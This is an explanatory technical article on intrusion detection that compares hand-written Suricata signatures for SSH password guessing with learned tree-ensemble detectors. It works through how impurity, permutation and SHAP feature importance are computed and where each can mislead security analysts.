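# Feature importance in learned network intrusion detectors, and whether analysts can trust learned rules over hand-written signatures

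## What do signatures, learned detectors and security analysts each do?

A network intrusion detection system is software, or sometimes a dedicated machine, that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when part of it resembles an attack. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) credits James Anderson with the term "intrusion detection" in the early 1980s and Dorothy Denning with the first functional system a few years later.

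A signature is a rule, written by a person, that states which packets or connections raise an alert. Learned detectors are newer, and use an algorithm to work out the conditions for an alert from labelled examples of attacks and harmless traffic. *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) reports that signatures are accurate on known attacks but miss new ones. Learned detectors often reach near-perfect scores on synthetic test data, yet few organisations run them. The paper attributes this to unreliable evaluation and the difficulty of seeing why a model made a decision.

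Feature importance is the standard remedy for that difficulty. It gives each input of the model, such as the length of a connection, a number that shows how much the model relies on it. An analyst can read a signature's text, but it is much less clear whether a list of numbers can do the same job as that text. The answer depends on what each kind of detector works with.

### From packets to a flow record

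Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet has headers, which carry the addresses of the sender and receiver and some control flags, and usually a payload, which is the content. The headers also carry port numbers, which direct the packet to the right program on the receiving machine. Web servers conventionally listen on port 80, and SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a machine remotely, on port 22.

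The manual of Zeek, an open-source network monitor, describes a connection in which a machine on a local network asks a web server for the front page of testmyids.com. The client sends a SYN packet (a request to connect), the server replies with a SYN-ACK, and the client acknowledges the reply. The client then requests the page, the server sends it, and each side closes the connection with a FIN packet. The exchange takes ten packets and about a quarter of a second, and Zeek condenses it into a flow record, a single line of values in *conn.log*.

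| Feature | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.254 s | How long the connection lasted |
| Bytes from client | 77 | Payload only, without headers |
| Bytes from server | 295 | Payload only, without headers |
| Packets from client | 6 | Includes packets with no payload |
| Packets from server | 4 | Includes packets with no payload |
| Connection state | SF | Normal opening and normal close |

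Other features are calculated from these values. The two sides exchanged 372 bytes of payload in 0.254 seconds, or roughly 1,460 bytes per second. Many tools also calculate the gaps between packets, the average packet size, and how much the gaps and sizes vary. Sarhan and colleagues compare a set of 43 features based on NetFlow, a format that network equipment commonly exports, with a set of 83 from the research tool CICFlowMeter.

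The condensed flow record leaves out the payload. This matters for a connection to testmyids.com, a site that exists to set off intrusion detectors. Its page is a line of text that a Unix machine prints for root, the administrator account, and a widely distributed signature matches exactly that text. A detector that inspects payloads will raise an alert, but the flow record shows only a small, ordinary web request.

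The numbers also depend partly on the tool that records them. Zeek leaves the final acknowledgement out of the duration, for reasons its documentation calls largely historic, and the documentation warns that byte counts may be inaccurate for large connections. Tools also differ in where they end one flow and start the next. Sarhan and colleagues ran CICFlowMeter on the packet captures behind ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from networked devices, and got 5.4 million records, 53% of them attacks. A NetFlow tool had produced 16.9 million records from the same captures, 64% of them attacks. A model trained on one tool's records therefore learns patterns that come from the tool as well as from the traffic.

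### A signature for SSH password guessing

An attacker can try to break into a machine over SSH by guessing one password after another. Servers normally close a connection after a few failed guesses, so the attacker keeps opening new ones. SSH encrypts the passwords, but anyone monitoring the network can still see one address opening many connections to port 22 in a short time. The following signature, written for the widely used open-source detector Suricata, detects that pattern.

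```
alert tcp $EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET 22 (msg:"Possible SSH password guessing"; flow:to_server; flags:S,12; threshold:type both, track by_src, count 10, seconds 60; classtype:attempted-recon; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

Suricata's *Rules Format* divides a signature into an action, a header and a list of options in parentheses. The action here is `alert`; `drop` would also block the packet. The header restricts the signature to TCP packets sent from any port on an outside address to port 22 on an inside one. TCP is the protocol that carries SSH. Each site defines its outside addresses (`$EXTERNAL_NET`) and inside addresses (`$HOME_NET`) in its configuration file. The arrow works in only one direction, so the server's replies never match.

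The next two options narrow the match to the opening packet of each connection. `flow:to_server` selects packets going from client to server. `flags:S,12` selects packets with only the SYN flag set, apart from two congestion flags, which may take either value. This reading of `flags:S,12` comes from a reply in the Suricata forum thread *Write a signature to match a single bit (drop for TCP SYN)*. The developers' ticket, Herz's *Add documentation for flags keyword*, records that the manual lacked an entry for the keyword. Adding `flow:established`, as many signatures do, would stop the rule from matching, because according to Suricata's *Flow Keywords*, a TCP connection counts as established only after the three-packet handshake, and the SYN comes before that.

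With `threshold`, Suricata keeps a separate tally for each source address (`track by_src`) and raises an alert once the tally reaches 10 within 60 seconds. `both` limits the output to one alert per source per period. The choice of setting changes how many alerts an analyst sees for the same attack. If an attacker opens 35 connections in a minute, `type both` gives one alert, according to Suricata's *Thresholding Keywords*, while `type threshold` resets the tally after each alert and gives three, at the 10th, 20th and 30th connection. A related keyword, `detection_filter`, alerts on every match once the count has passed the limit, so it gives about 25.

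The remaining options are for people. Suricata's *Meta Keywords* states that they do not affect traffic inspection. `msg` is the text that appears with the alert. `classtype` assigns a category, which sets a priority. `sid` is the signature's unique number, and `rev` is its version. Many published signatures also carry a `reference`, a link to a page about the attack.

People can easily read more into such a rule than it contains. In 2016, a user asked on the mailing list for Snort, an older detector with a very similar rule language, what a signature much like this one meant. Elliot Anderson (2016), in *Re: Snort rules*, replied that it would alert on five failed attempts in 30 seconds from one address. But the rule counted SYN packets, so it could not distinguish failed logins from successful ones, and a backup script that reconnected five times in half a minute would also have triggered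 it. The numbers in these rules are also a matter of judgement. An attacker who opens nine connections a minute, for example, stays under the limit of ten.

Signatures can also test some of the values found in flow records. Suricata, for example, has keywords for a flow's age and for its packet and byte counts in each direction. Learned detectors therefore differ from signatures in deriving their conditions from training data, not simply in working with numbers.

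### How trees classify a flow record

A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature with a fixed value, and the answer determines which test comes next. The sequence ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output, usually the share of training examples at that leaf that were attacks.

The training algorithm picks the tests, often using Gini impurity to measure how mixed a group is. Gini impurity equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of attacks, so it is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. In an invented example, 100 labelled flow records, 50 from password guessing and 50 benign, start at 0.5. They are then split by whether the destination port is 22. The port 22 group has 60 records, of which 48 are attacks, and the other group has 40, of which 2 are attacks. The impurities are 0.32 and 0.095, and their average, weighted by group size,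 is 0.23. The algorithm tries every feature and cut-off, keeps the split with the lowest weighted average, and repeats the process inside each group.

Among the 60 records on port 22, the best second test might be whether the server sent fewer than 3,000 bytes, since a refused login ends soon after the encryption set-up. If 50 records pass and 48 of those are attacks, the leaf gives a 96% probability of attack. The path to that leaf, port 22 and fewer than 3,000 bytes from the server, is a learned rule that looks rather like a signature. But no person chose the 3,000-byte threshold, and the rule has no message, reference or author to ask.

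This rule also tests each connection alone, whereas the signature above counts connections over a minute. A tree can use counts only if the flow record includes them, and some records do. One feature that Sarhan and colleagues mention, `same_srv_rate`, is the share of a machine's recent connections that went to the same service.

A single tree grown deep enough will fit noise in its training data, so practitioners combine many trees. A random forest is one of the two main ways to do this. Each tree trains on a random resample of the records and chooses each split from a random subset of the features. The trees make different mistakes, and averaging their outputs cancels many of them. If 430 of 500 trees classify a record as an attack, the forest's score is 0.86.

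Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. The model starts from a constant, and every new tree trains on the errors that remain after the trees before it. The total is

F(x) = F₀ + η·h₁(x) + η·h₂(x) + … + η·h_M(x),

where x is the flow record, F₀ the starting constant, h₁ to h_M the outputs of the trees, and η a small number that keeps any one tree from dominating. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)) then turns the total into a probability. With a start of −1.0 and three trees that contribute 0.8, 1.1 and 0.6 after scaling, F is 1.5 and the probability of attack is 0.82. Real models add up hundreds of trees.

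Tree-based models suit flow records well. The columns mix seconds, bytes, port numbers and flags, on scales that differ by factors of millions, but a tree uses only the order of the values in each column, so they don't need rescaling. A few enormous downloads do not distort a cut-off at 3,000 bytes. Network behaviour often changes abruptly (port 22 and port 23 are unrelated services), and thresholds capture these changes, which smooth functions fit poorly. Trees also tend to ignore unhelpful columns, and they run fast on ordinary processors. Deep neural networks are another option, and Neupane and colleagues describe them as widely used in intrusion detection research for their high detection rates.

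Combining trees makes a model harder to understand. A person can follow two tests on paper but not 500 trees with dozens of tests each, so people turn to importance scores. Neupane and colleagues separate local explanations, which account for a single prediction, from global ones, which account for the model's behaviour as a whole. An analyst investigating a single alert mostly needs a local explanation.

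Training requires labels, and most published work takes them from a few public datasets. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 competition dataset drawn from simulated military traffic. UNSW-NB15 comes from a 2015 testbed at the University of New South Wales, and CIC-IDS2017 comes from five days of staged activity at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. The correct labels are known because the attacks in all three datasets were staged, but for the same reason it is unclear how well the results carry over to a real network.

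### What happens to an alert

Alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems around the clock. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, making the first decision on whether each one is real and needs action. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that Tier 1 escalates. Tier 3 analysts search for intruders whom no alert has caught and, after a break-in, reconstruct what happened.

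Before a person sees an alert, it passes through a central system that collects the output of every detector in the organisation. Software in that system may discard alerts that are very probably harmless, rank the rest, and group those that seem to belong to one incident. This filtering and sorting is needed because of the volume of data. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports of large companies whose systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and run hundreds to thousands of detection rules. Analysts who face too many poor alerts cope in risky ways, such as suppressing whole categories or reading only those marked severe. The survey's definition of alert fatigue includes the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision and the drop in an analyst's accuracy over a shift.

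When the SSH signature fires, the alert shows the time, the signature's number and revision, the message, the category and priority, and the two addresses with their ports. The analyst can open the signature and see that ten connections in a minute were enough to trigger it. Reading the rule can suggest an innocent cause and a way to check it, as in *Numerous ET SCAN Potential SSH Scan OUTBOUND alerts. Is Pfsense infected?*, a thread on the forum of the firewall maker Netgate. A user had hundreds of alerts about SSH scanning from inside the network and feared an infection. Another user quoted the signature, pointed out that five outbound attempts in 120 seconds would trigger it, and asked whether the first user had been making SSH connections.

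The analyst can then look beyond the alert to check who owns the source address, whether it belongs to a scanner that the organisation runs, and whether any login succeeded. Zeek gives every connection an identifier that links its flow record to more detailed logs, and its SSH log can mark a login as successful and show whether it was inbound or outbound. These logs also need care. In one example in Zeek's manual, the log recorded zero login attempts for a session that, according to the manual, definitely had at least one. The server's own records are better evidence, because the server accepts or refuses each password.

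Even a true alert may need no response. The security company Elastic publishes a rule that matches repeated login failures in such server records. The accompanying guide, *Potential External Linux SSH Brute Force Detected*, warns of a lot of noise on any machine whose SSH service faces the internet, because attackers scan for these machines and try passwords on them. The guessing in those cases is real, so the main question at triage is whether it succeeded.

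When a learned detector raises an alert, the analyst has the same flow record and logs, but a score instead of a signature to inspect. The score may come with a list of the features that contributed most to it.

### Four questions inside "trust"

Sarhan and colleagues write that organisations hesitate to trust learned detectors because the reasoning is hard to explain. Neupane and colleagues write that explainable intrusion detection aims to build operators' trust and give them more control. Trust in this sense includes several things that can each hold without the others, and each requires different evidence.

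Suppose a learned detector flags a connection to port 22, and the explanation ranks "bytes from server" as the main reason. The explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. Someone with access to the model can test this without knowing anything about security, by changing the byte count, running the model again and seeing whether the score moves. The explanation is plausible if it agrees with what an expert would expect. This one probably is, since refused logins are short. An expert can judge plausibility without access to the model, so it is easy to assess and easy to mistake for faithfulness.

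The explanation is useful if analysts who have it judge alerts more accurately, or equally well in less time, than analysts who do not. Only an experiment with people can establish that. The detector is correct about this connection if somebody was in fact guessing passwords. Analysts can settle that with the server's login records, but not with any explanation of the model.

Most combinations of these properties can occur. If a model relied on some quirk of the machines that launched the attacks in the laboratory, a faithful explanation would look absurd to an expert, which would be a valuable warning about the detector. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would hide the same fault. An alert can also be right, with an explanation both faithful and plausible, and still not help the analyst, because "bytes from server" does not indicate what to look up next.

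There is little doubt that a signature is faithful, because the text the analyst reads is the condition Suricata runs. But people can still explain a signature wrongly or not know what its alert implies. Anderson's reply on the Snort list gave a plausible explanation of a rule, but the rule tested something else. The Netgate user could see the message of a legible signature and still could not tell whether the firewall was infected.

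## How is feature importance calculated from an ensemble of trees?

The feature list shown with a learned detector's score usually comes from one of three calculations. Impurity importance adds up how much each feature helped separate attacks from benign traffic during training. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values worsens the trained model's performance. SHAP values divide a single prediction among the features. These calculations measure different things and can rank the same features differently, even in a tiny model.

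An invented detector serves as an example small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1, an alert, if the source has recently opened many connections (condition A) and the connection is short (condition B). Otherwise it outputs 0. A holds for 10% of flows and B for 50%, independently, so both hold for 5%. In this example, those 5% are exactly the attacks, so the detector makes no mistakes.

### Impurity importance

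Every split in a tree lowers the Gini impurity of the training data, and impurity importance credits that fall to the feature in the split. For a feature j,

importance of j = sum, over all splits on j, of (n / N) × (G − G′),

where n is the number of training records that reach the split, N is the total number of records, G is their impurity before the split, and G′ is the weighted average impurity of the two groups after it. In a forest, the software averages this sum over the trees. Other names for the measure are Gini importance and mean decrease in impurity. Gradient boosting libraries offer a close relative called gain, which counts the fall in the model's error instead.

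Impurity-based importance measures how much the splits on a feature reduced the mixing of classes in the training data. It requires almost no extra computation, because the training algorithm already calculates each reduction to choose its splits.

In the example, 5% of all flows are attacks, so the starting impurity is 1 − 0.05² − 0.95² = 0.095. The tree splits on A first. The 90% of flows without A contain no attacks and have an impurity of 0. Half of the 10% with A are attacks, so that group's impurity is 0.5. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so A is credited with a decrease of 0.095 − 0.05 = 0.045. The tree then splits the group with A on B, which separates attacks from benign flows perfectly. Impurity in that group drops from 0.5 to 0, and the group holds 10% of all flows, so B is credited with 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.050, slightly more than A.

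### Permutation importance

Permutation importance starts from a finished model and a set of labelled flows. Someone shuffles one column, so that each flow gets another flow's value for that feature, and runs the model again. The shuffle leaves the column's overall distribution intact but breaks its connection to the labels. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a widely used machine learning library, gives the formula

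importance of j = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K,

where s is the model's score on the intact data and s₁ to s_K are its scores after K separate shuffles of column j. The score is often accuracy. The formula answers the question of how much the model's performance depends on this feature.

Shuffling A changes a flow's prediction only if B holds and the flow's new value of A differs from the old one. B holds for half the flows, and the two values of A differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model therefore gets 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 of the flows wrong, and accuracy falls from 1 to 0.91. Shuffling B changes a prediction only if A holds (probability 0.1) and B's value changes (probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5), so accuracy falls by 0.05. A's permutation importance of 0.09 is therefore well above B's 0.05.

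Accuracy is an awkward measure when attacks are rare. A detector that never raised an alert would be right 95% of the time here, which is higher than the 91% accuracy that remains after shuffling A. Precision, which is closer to what an analyst experiences, falls from 100% to 10% after shuffling A and to 50% after shuffling B.

Permutation importance requires one pass through the data for every shuffle of every feature. For the 43 NetFlow features that Sarhan and colleagues used, ten shuffles each would take 430 passes. The method also needs correct labels, which live traffic lacks. Correlated features distort the results, because the model can partly recover the information lost from a shuffled feature by using the others. Like impurity importance, the method gives only a global explanation.

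### Why the two measures disagree

The order of the splits causes the reversal. The tree splits on A first, while the attacks are still mixed with other traffic, and this leaves a group that is only half attacks. The split on B then separates that group completely, and the whole gain from that split counts toward B's importance.

A tree that split on B first would make exactly the same predictions. Its first split would create a short-connection group with 10% attacks and an impurity of 0.18, and a long-connection group with no attacks. The weighted average impurity would be 0.09, so B's importance would be only 0.095 − 0.09 = 0.005. The later split on A would give A an importance of 0.09.

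If its choice of splits is unrestricted, the training algorithm will not build that second tree, because it picks the split with the largest immediate fall, and 0.045 is larger than 0.005. It puts the more informative feature at the top, where that feature receives less credit. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a medical example of the same fault. One tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Another tree makes the same predictions but adds 10 points for any patient with a cough. Cough matters more in this tree, so the algorithm moves it to the top, and its share of the total gain drops from 67% to 44%.

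Random forests reduce this effect by limiting which features each split can use. If the first split in each tree had only one feature to choose from, half the trees would start with A and half with B. The averages would be 0.0675 for A and 0.0275 for B, so A would again rank above B. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, note that gain becomes consistent in the limit of infinitely many fully grown, totally random trees. Deployed ensembles don't meet these conditions, so their rankings still depend partly on how the trees happened to grow.

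### The bias towards features with many values

Impurity importance can also favour some types of feature over others, regardless of the order of the splits. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated datasets of 120 records with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the features was related to the label, so a sound measure should have scored them all alike. Over 1,000 simulations, average Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories.

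The cause is the number of chances each feature gets to supply the best split. A feature with two categories allows one split, one with four allows seven, and one with twenty allows more than half a million. A numerical feature with a thousand distinct values allows 999 cut-offs. With that many attempts, some split will look good by luck. In a flow record, this gives duration and bytes per second an advantage over a yes-or-no flag.

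Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category feature informative, with a 30% chance of a positive label in one category and 70% in the other. Gini importance still failed to identify it. Permutation importance did much better. Its average for useless features stayed near zero, but it varied more between runs for features with many categories, so a useless feature could still sometimes rank first. With an ordinary random forest, the informative feature ranked first in about 93% of runs. That fell to 19% when the link was very weak (45% against 55%), about what guessing among five features would achieve. Using a forest that chooses splits by a statistical test and samples records without replacement raised the two figures to 99% and 37%.

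Those samples were tiny, while flow datasets often have millions of records, so chance should matter little near the top of a tree. But it matters again lower down in deep trees, where the groups being split are small. scikit-learn's manual warns that an overfitted model can give high impurity importance to features that don't help predict new data, and recommends calculating permutation importance on data the model has not seen. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) describes a correction that removes the bias from impurity importance and is almost as fast to compute.

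An extreme case is a column that numbers the rows, which has a different value for every record. Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026), in *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset*, removed such a column, FlowID, from a dataset of drone traffic because it had distorted the feature importances in earlier work. The bias may not be the only reason FlowID scored well, since a row number can also reveal the label if the file groups attacks together.

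### SHAP values

If the order of the features affects how much credit each one gets, one remedy is to average the credit over every possible order. SHAP values do this for a single prediction. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who contributed to it. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) compares the method to setting salaries in a company.

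The calculation needs a value v(S) for every subset S of the features, namely the output to expect from the model when only the features in S are known. With M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum, over all subsets S without i, of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change when feature i becomes known. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The result answers the question of how much each feature moved this prediction away from the average one.

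For a flow that sets off an alert in the example, we need the expected output in four cases. When nothing is known, it is 0.05, the overall share of alerts. When only A is known to hold, the output is 1 whenever B also holds, so the expected output is 0.5. When only B is known to hold, it is 0.1, and when both are known to hold, it is 1. A and B can become known in two possible orders.

- With A first, A raises the expectation from 0.05 to 0.5 and gets 0.45. B raises it from 0.5 to 1 and gets 0.5.
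- With B first, B raises it from 0.05 to 0.1 and gets 0.05. A raises it from 0.1 to 1 and gets 0.9.

The averages are (0.45 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.675 for A and (0.5 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.275 for B. They add up to 0.95, which is the difference between the output, 1, and the base value, 0.05.

A gets a larger SHAP value than B only because it is rarer. The rule treats the two conditions identically, and if A also held for half of all flows, each would get 0.375. So a SHAP value depends on the traffic used for comparison as well as on the model. The two values also don't show how much of the effect came from A and B together. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* for reporting the individual and joint effects separately. In this alert, A contributes 0.45 alone, B contributes 0.05 alone, and the combination adds another 0.45, which the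 SHAP values split evenly between A and B.

The usual argument for SHAP values is that no other method satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The values must add up to the difference being explained, a feature that never changes the output must get zero, and features with equivalent roles must get equal credit. The values must also be consistent, meaning that a feature's value cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more, which rules out the fever-and-cough fault. However, the proof does not specify how to calculate v(S), the model's output for a flow with some features unknown.

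A feature's global score is the average of its absolute SHAP values over many flows. In the example, calculating it requires the values for all four kinds of flow.

| Flow | Share of flows | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both hold (alert) | 5% | 0.675 | 0.275 |
| Only A holds | 5% | 0.225 | −0.275 |
| Only B holds | 45% | −0.075 | 0.025 |
| Neither holds | 45% | −0.025 | −0.025 |

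The average for A is 0.05 × 0.675 + 0.05 × 0.225 + 0.45 × 0.075 + 0.45 × 0.025 = 0.09. The average for B is 0.05 × 0.275 + 0.05 × 0.275 + 0.45 × 0.025 + 0.45 × 0.025 = 0.05. More than 60% of A's total comes from flows that never raised an alert, so a global ranking partly reflects traffic that no analyst looks at.

These averages equal the permutation scores, as they always do for a perfectly accurate rule made of two independent conditions joined by "and". The two measures generally differ. If a model has learned to rely on a feature that is pure noise, that feature's SHAP values will be large because it changes the output, but its permutation importance on new data will be close to zero because shuffling it does not reduce accuracy.

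### How TreeSHAP uses the trees

Applying the formula directly means evaluating every subset of features, and 43 features have about 8.8 trillion subsets. Lundberg and colleagues estimated in 2019 that sampling methods would also be slow, needing almost two days of processor time to give precise values for a medical dataset with 10,745 records and 333 features. Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes exact values quickly by using the structure of the trees.

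To find v(S) for one tree, the algorithm works down from the top. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the branch the flow would take. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way. In the example tree, if only B is known, the algorithm follows both branches at the split on A and gets 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, as above.

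Repeating that walk for every subset would still take too long. TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of the subsets would reach each branch. It keeps a separate tally for each subset size because the weights in the formula depend on size. At a leaf, it removes each feature on the path from the tally in turn to calculate that feature's credit. It can ignore features that are not on the path, since they don't affect whether the flow reaches that leaf. It then adds up the credits over all the leaves and trees.

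Tree SHAP's running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth, instead of doubling with each new feature. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that it explained one prediction in 0.08 seconds for a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10, built with the gradient boosting library XGBoost.

This version of TreeSHAP is called path-dependent because it fills in absent features from the training counts along each path. The interventional version fills them in from a background dataset of real flows. It combines the flow being explained with one background flow, building hybrids that take the features in S from the first and the rest from the second. Laberge and Pequignot work through an example similar to comparing an alert with a flow where neither condition holds, and each condition gets exactly one half. The algorithm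 repeats the calculation for every background flow and averages the results.

In the example, 45% of background flows have neither condition, so A and B each get half the credit. Another 45% have only B, so A gets a credit of 1. In 5% only A holds, so B gets 1, and in the last 5% both hold, so neither gets any. The average for A is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.675, and for B it is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.275.

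The two versions agree here because A and B are independent. Suppose instead that 90% of flows with A are short, while the overall rates stay at 10% and 50%. The interventional values for an alert are then 0.655 for A and 0.255 for B, whatever the shape of the tree. The path-dependent values are 0.855 and 0.055 if the tree splits on A first, but 0.615 and 0.295 if it splits on B first, although both trees make identical predictions. Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen and that more data does not fix it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two equivalent trees for which path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features differently.

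Explanations from the interventional version can depend on the model's output for impossible traffic, because a hybrid can be a flow that could never occur, such as one with two packets and five megabytes of payload. This version is also slower, since its running time grows in proportion to the number of background flows. The documentation of SHAP, the software package that implements both versions, suggests using 100 to 1,000 of them. By default, the package uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise. Two people can therefore get different numbers for the same alert from the same model because only one of them supplied background data.

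The units of SHAP values can also cause confusion because they depend on the model. For an XGBoost classifier, the package by default explains the raw total F, which is on the log-odds scale, before the model converts it into a probability. A SHAP value of 1 on that scale raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% to only 98%. For scikit-learn's random forests, the values are already in units of probability.

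LIME is a common alternative for models that are not made of trees. It generates many slightly altered copies of a record, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, but they can change from run to run because the alterations are random.

### The plots that analysts see

Software usually presents SHAP values in three kinds of plot. A bar plot shows each feature's average absolute SHAP value. A summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot, has a row for each feature and a dot for each flow. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, its colour shows whether the feature's own value was low or high, and dots pile up where many flows have similar SHAP values. A waterfall plot explains a single flow by starting at the average output and adding each feature's contribution in turn to reach the output for that flow. For the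 alert in the example, it would start at 0.05, add 0.275 for B and 0.675 for A, and end at 1. According to the package's documentation, the waterfall plot sorts features by the size of their contributions and, by default, groups the smallest together when there are more than ten features.

Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, show all three types of explanation for a 100-tree XGBoost model trained to separate attacks from benign flows in CIC-IDS2017. The features ranked most important include the flow's duration, its bytes and packets per second, the number of packets from the client, their average length, and the destination port. Vela and Pellicer consider the match between these features and indicators that investigators already use to be perhaps their most significant finding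 about explainability. This match is evidence that the ranking is plausible, in the sense used in the previous section.

A feature importance bar doesn't show whether high or low values of the feature affected the output, so it is easy to misinterpret. Vela and Pellicer describe password guessing as many short connections and port scanning as a series of extremely short flows. But in their table of forensic interpretations, they explain the importance of duration in both attacks as "persistent connections". A long bar is compatible with either reading, because it shows only that duration affected the output.

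The colours in a summary plot can settle such questions and reveal unexpected effects. Sarhan and colleagues describe an earlier study of a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, in which a high rate of connection errors pushed predictions towards benign. Failed connections are typical of scans and some floods, so an expert would want to know why. Summary plots also show rare, large effects that an average hides. In the two-condition example, A's bar would be 0.09 long, while the dots for the 5% of flows that raised alerts would sit at 0.675.

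The local explanation in Vela and Pellicer's study is for one malicious flow. Duration and bytes per second push the output furthest towards "attack", and the average length of the client's packets pushes it slightly the other way. Vela and Pellicer suggest that an investigator could report this as a prolonged, high-volume transfer consistent with exfiltration, the theft of data from a network. The plot supports the description of the transfer, but the idea of exfiltration comes from the person reading it, because the model had learned to distinguish attacks only from benign traffic and not from each other. Vela and Pellicer caution that SHAP values do not show causes and cannot prove malicious intent, and they have not yet tried the method with practising forensic examiners.

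## What does a written rule tell an analyst that importance scores do not?

Emerging Threats, a public collection of signatures for Suricata and Snort, has one for SSH password guessing that checks the client's software as well as the number of connections. Radiflow's *ET SCAN LibSSH Based Frequent SSH Connections Likely BruteForce Attack*, a reference page for users of an industrial network monitor, reproduces the signature. It applies to established connections from outside addresses to port 22 on inside addresses. The client must send the text `SSH-` and, within the next 20 bytes, `libssh`. SSH programs open each connection with an unencrypted line that names their software, and libssh is a library that many of them use. Suricata raises an alert when one source has sent five such packets in 30 seconds.

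Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani published an importance list for the same kind of attack in *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, the paper that introduced CIC-IDS2017. They ran Patator, a password-guessing tool, from a Kali Linux machine against an Ubuntu server, calculated 80 flow statistics with CICFlowMeter and trained a random forest on them. These four features got the highest weights for SSH password guessing.

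| Feature | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Init Win F.Bytes | 0.0079 | Data the client is ready to receive when the connection opens |
| Subflow F.Bytes | 0.0052 | Average bytes from the client per subflow (a stretch without a long pause) |
| Total Len F.Packets | 0.0034 | Total bytes from the client |
| ACK Flag Count | 0.0007 | Packets that acknowledge earlier data |

The weights are hard to interpret even as importance scores. For each attack, Sharafaldin and colleagues multiplied each feature's importance in the whole dataset by its average standardised value in that attack's flows. A feature can therefore score highly either because the forest relies on it or because the attack produces extreme values. The top weight for infiltration is 4.3, although the impurity importances of all features add up to 1.

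### What each one supplies

An analyst can use the signature to work out why an alert did or did not occur. Four matching connections in 30 seconds would not trigger it, and neither would fifty from a client that names different software, because all the conditions must be met. The list of importance scores has no cut-offs and doesn't show how conditions combine or whether high or low values are suspicious. A SHAP plot for a single alert can show the direction of each feature's effect, but it has no cut-offs either.

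An analyst who has the packets can also open one and find the word `libssh`, which the signature matches. Averages and totals do not appear in any packet, so a tool has to calculate them.

The signature's message names the suspected attack, and its category, `attempted-admin`, means an attempt to gain administrator access. The top feature in the importance list, Init Win F.Bytes, also has the highest weight for guessing passwords over FTP (a file transfer protocol), for web attacks and for port scans. An analyst who saw it at the top of the list could not tell which of the four attacks had set off the detector.

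Information about a signature's origin is less complete. Suricata has no keyword for an author, so the analyst has to infer the publisher from the "ET" in the message and from the signature's number. Radiflow's copy has a new number, but its reference leads to the Emerging Threats page for the old one. The copy is at revision 6 but does not record what changed. Its creation and update dates are both 30 July 2010. An example signature in Suricata's manual, for an old version of Internet Explorer, has the same creation date, so the date probably marks a bulk import.

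A signature's documentation can also be wrong. Snort's page for the signature "SSH brute force login attempt" describes a different attack, in which a flaw in the program freeSSHd lets attackers bypass the login. An analyst can catch that kind of mistake by comparing the explanation with the signature's conditions. A misleading caption on an importance chart is harder to catch because the chart contains no conditions to compare it with.

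### What flow statistics measure

Three common statistics, all for the "forward" direction, show how much a flow record leaves out. According to *Applications*, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's page describing CICFlowMeter, the first packet in a flow determines the forward direction. This is normally client to server. If recording starts mid-connection and the server sends the next packet, the labels are reversed.

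`Init_Win_bytes_forward`, the full name of the top feature in the list, comes from the TCP header. Each side of a connection tells the other how much data it can accept before it has to send an acknowledgement. This amount is called the window, and the feature records the client's first value. The operating system usually sets it, and Linux machines of that period commonly used 29,200 bytes. A password guesser and an administrator's SSH client on the same machine would therefore normally have the same value, while the same guesser on Windows might have a different one. A proxy that opens connections for its users would replace their values with its own.

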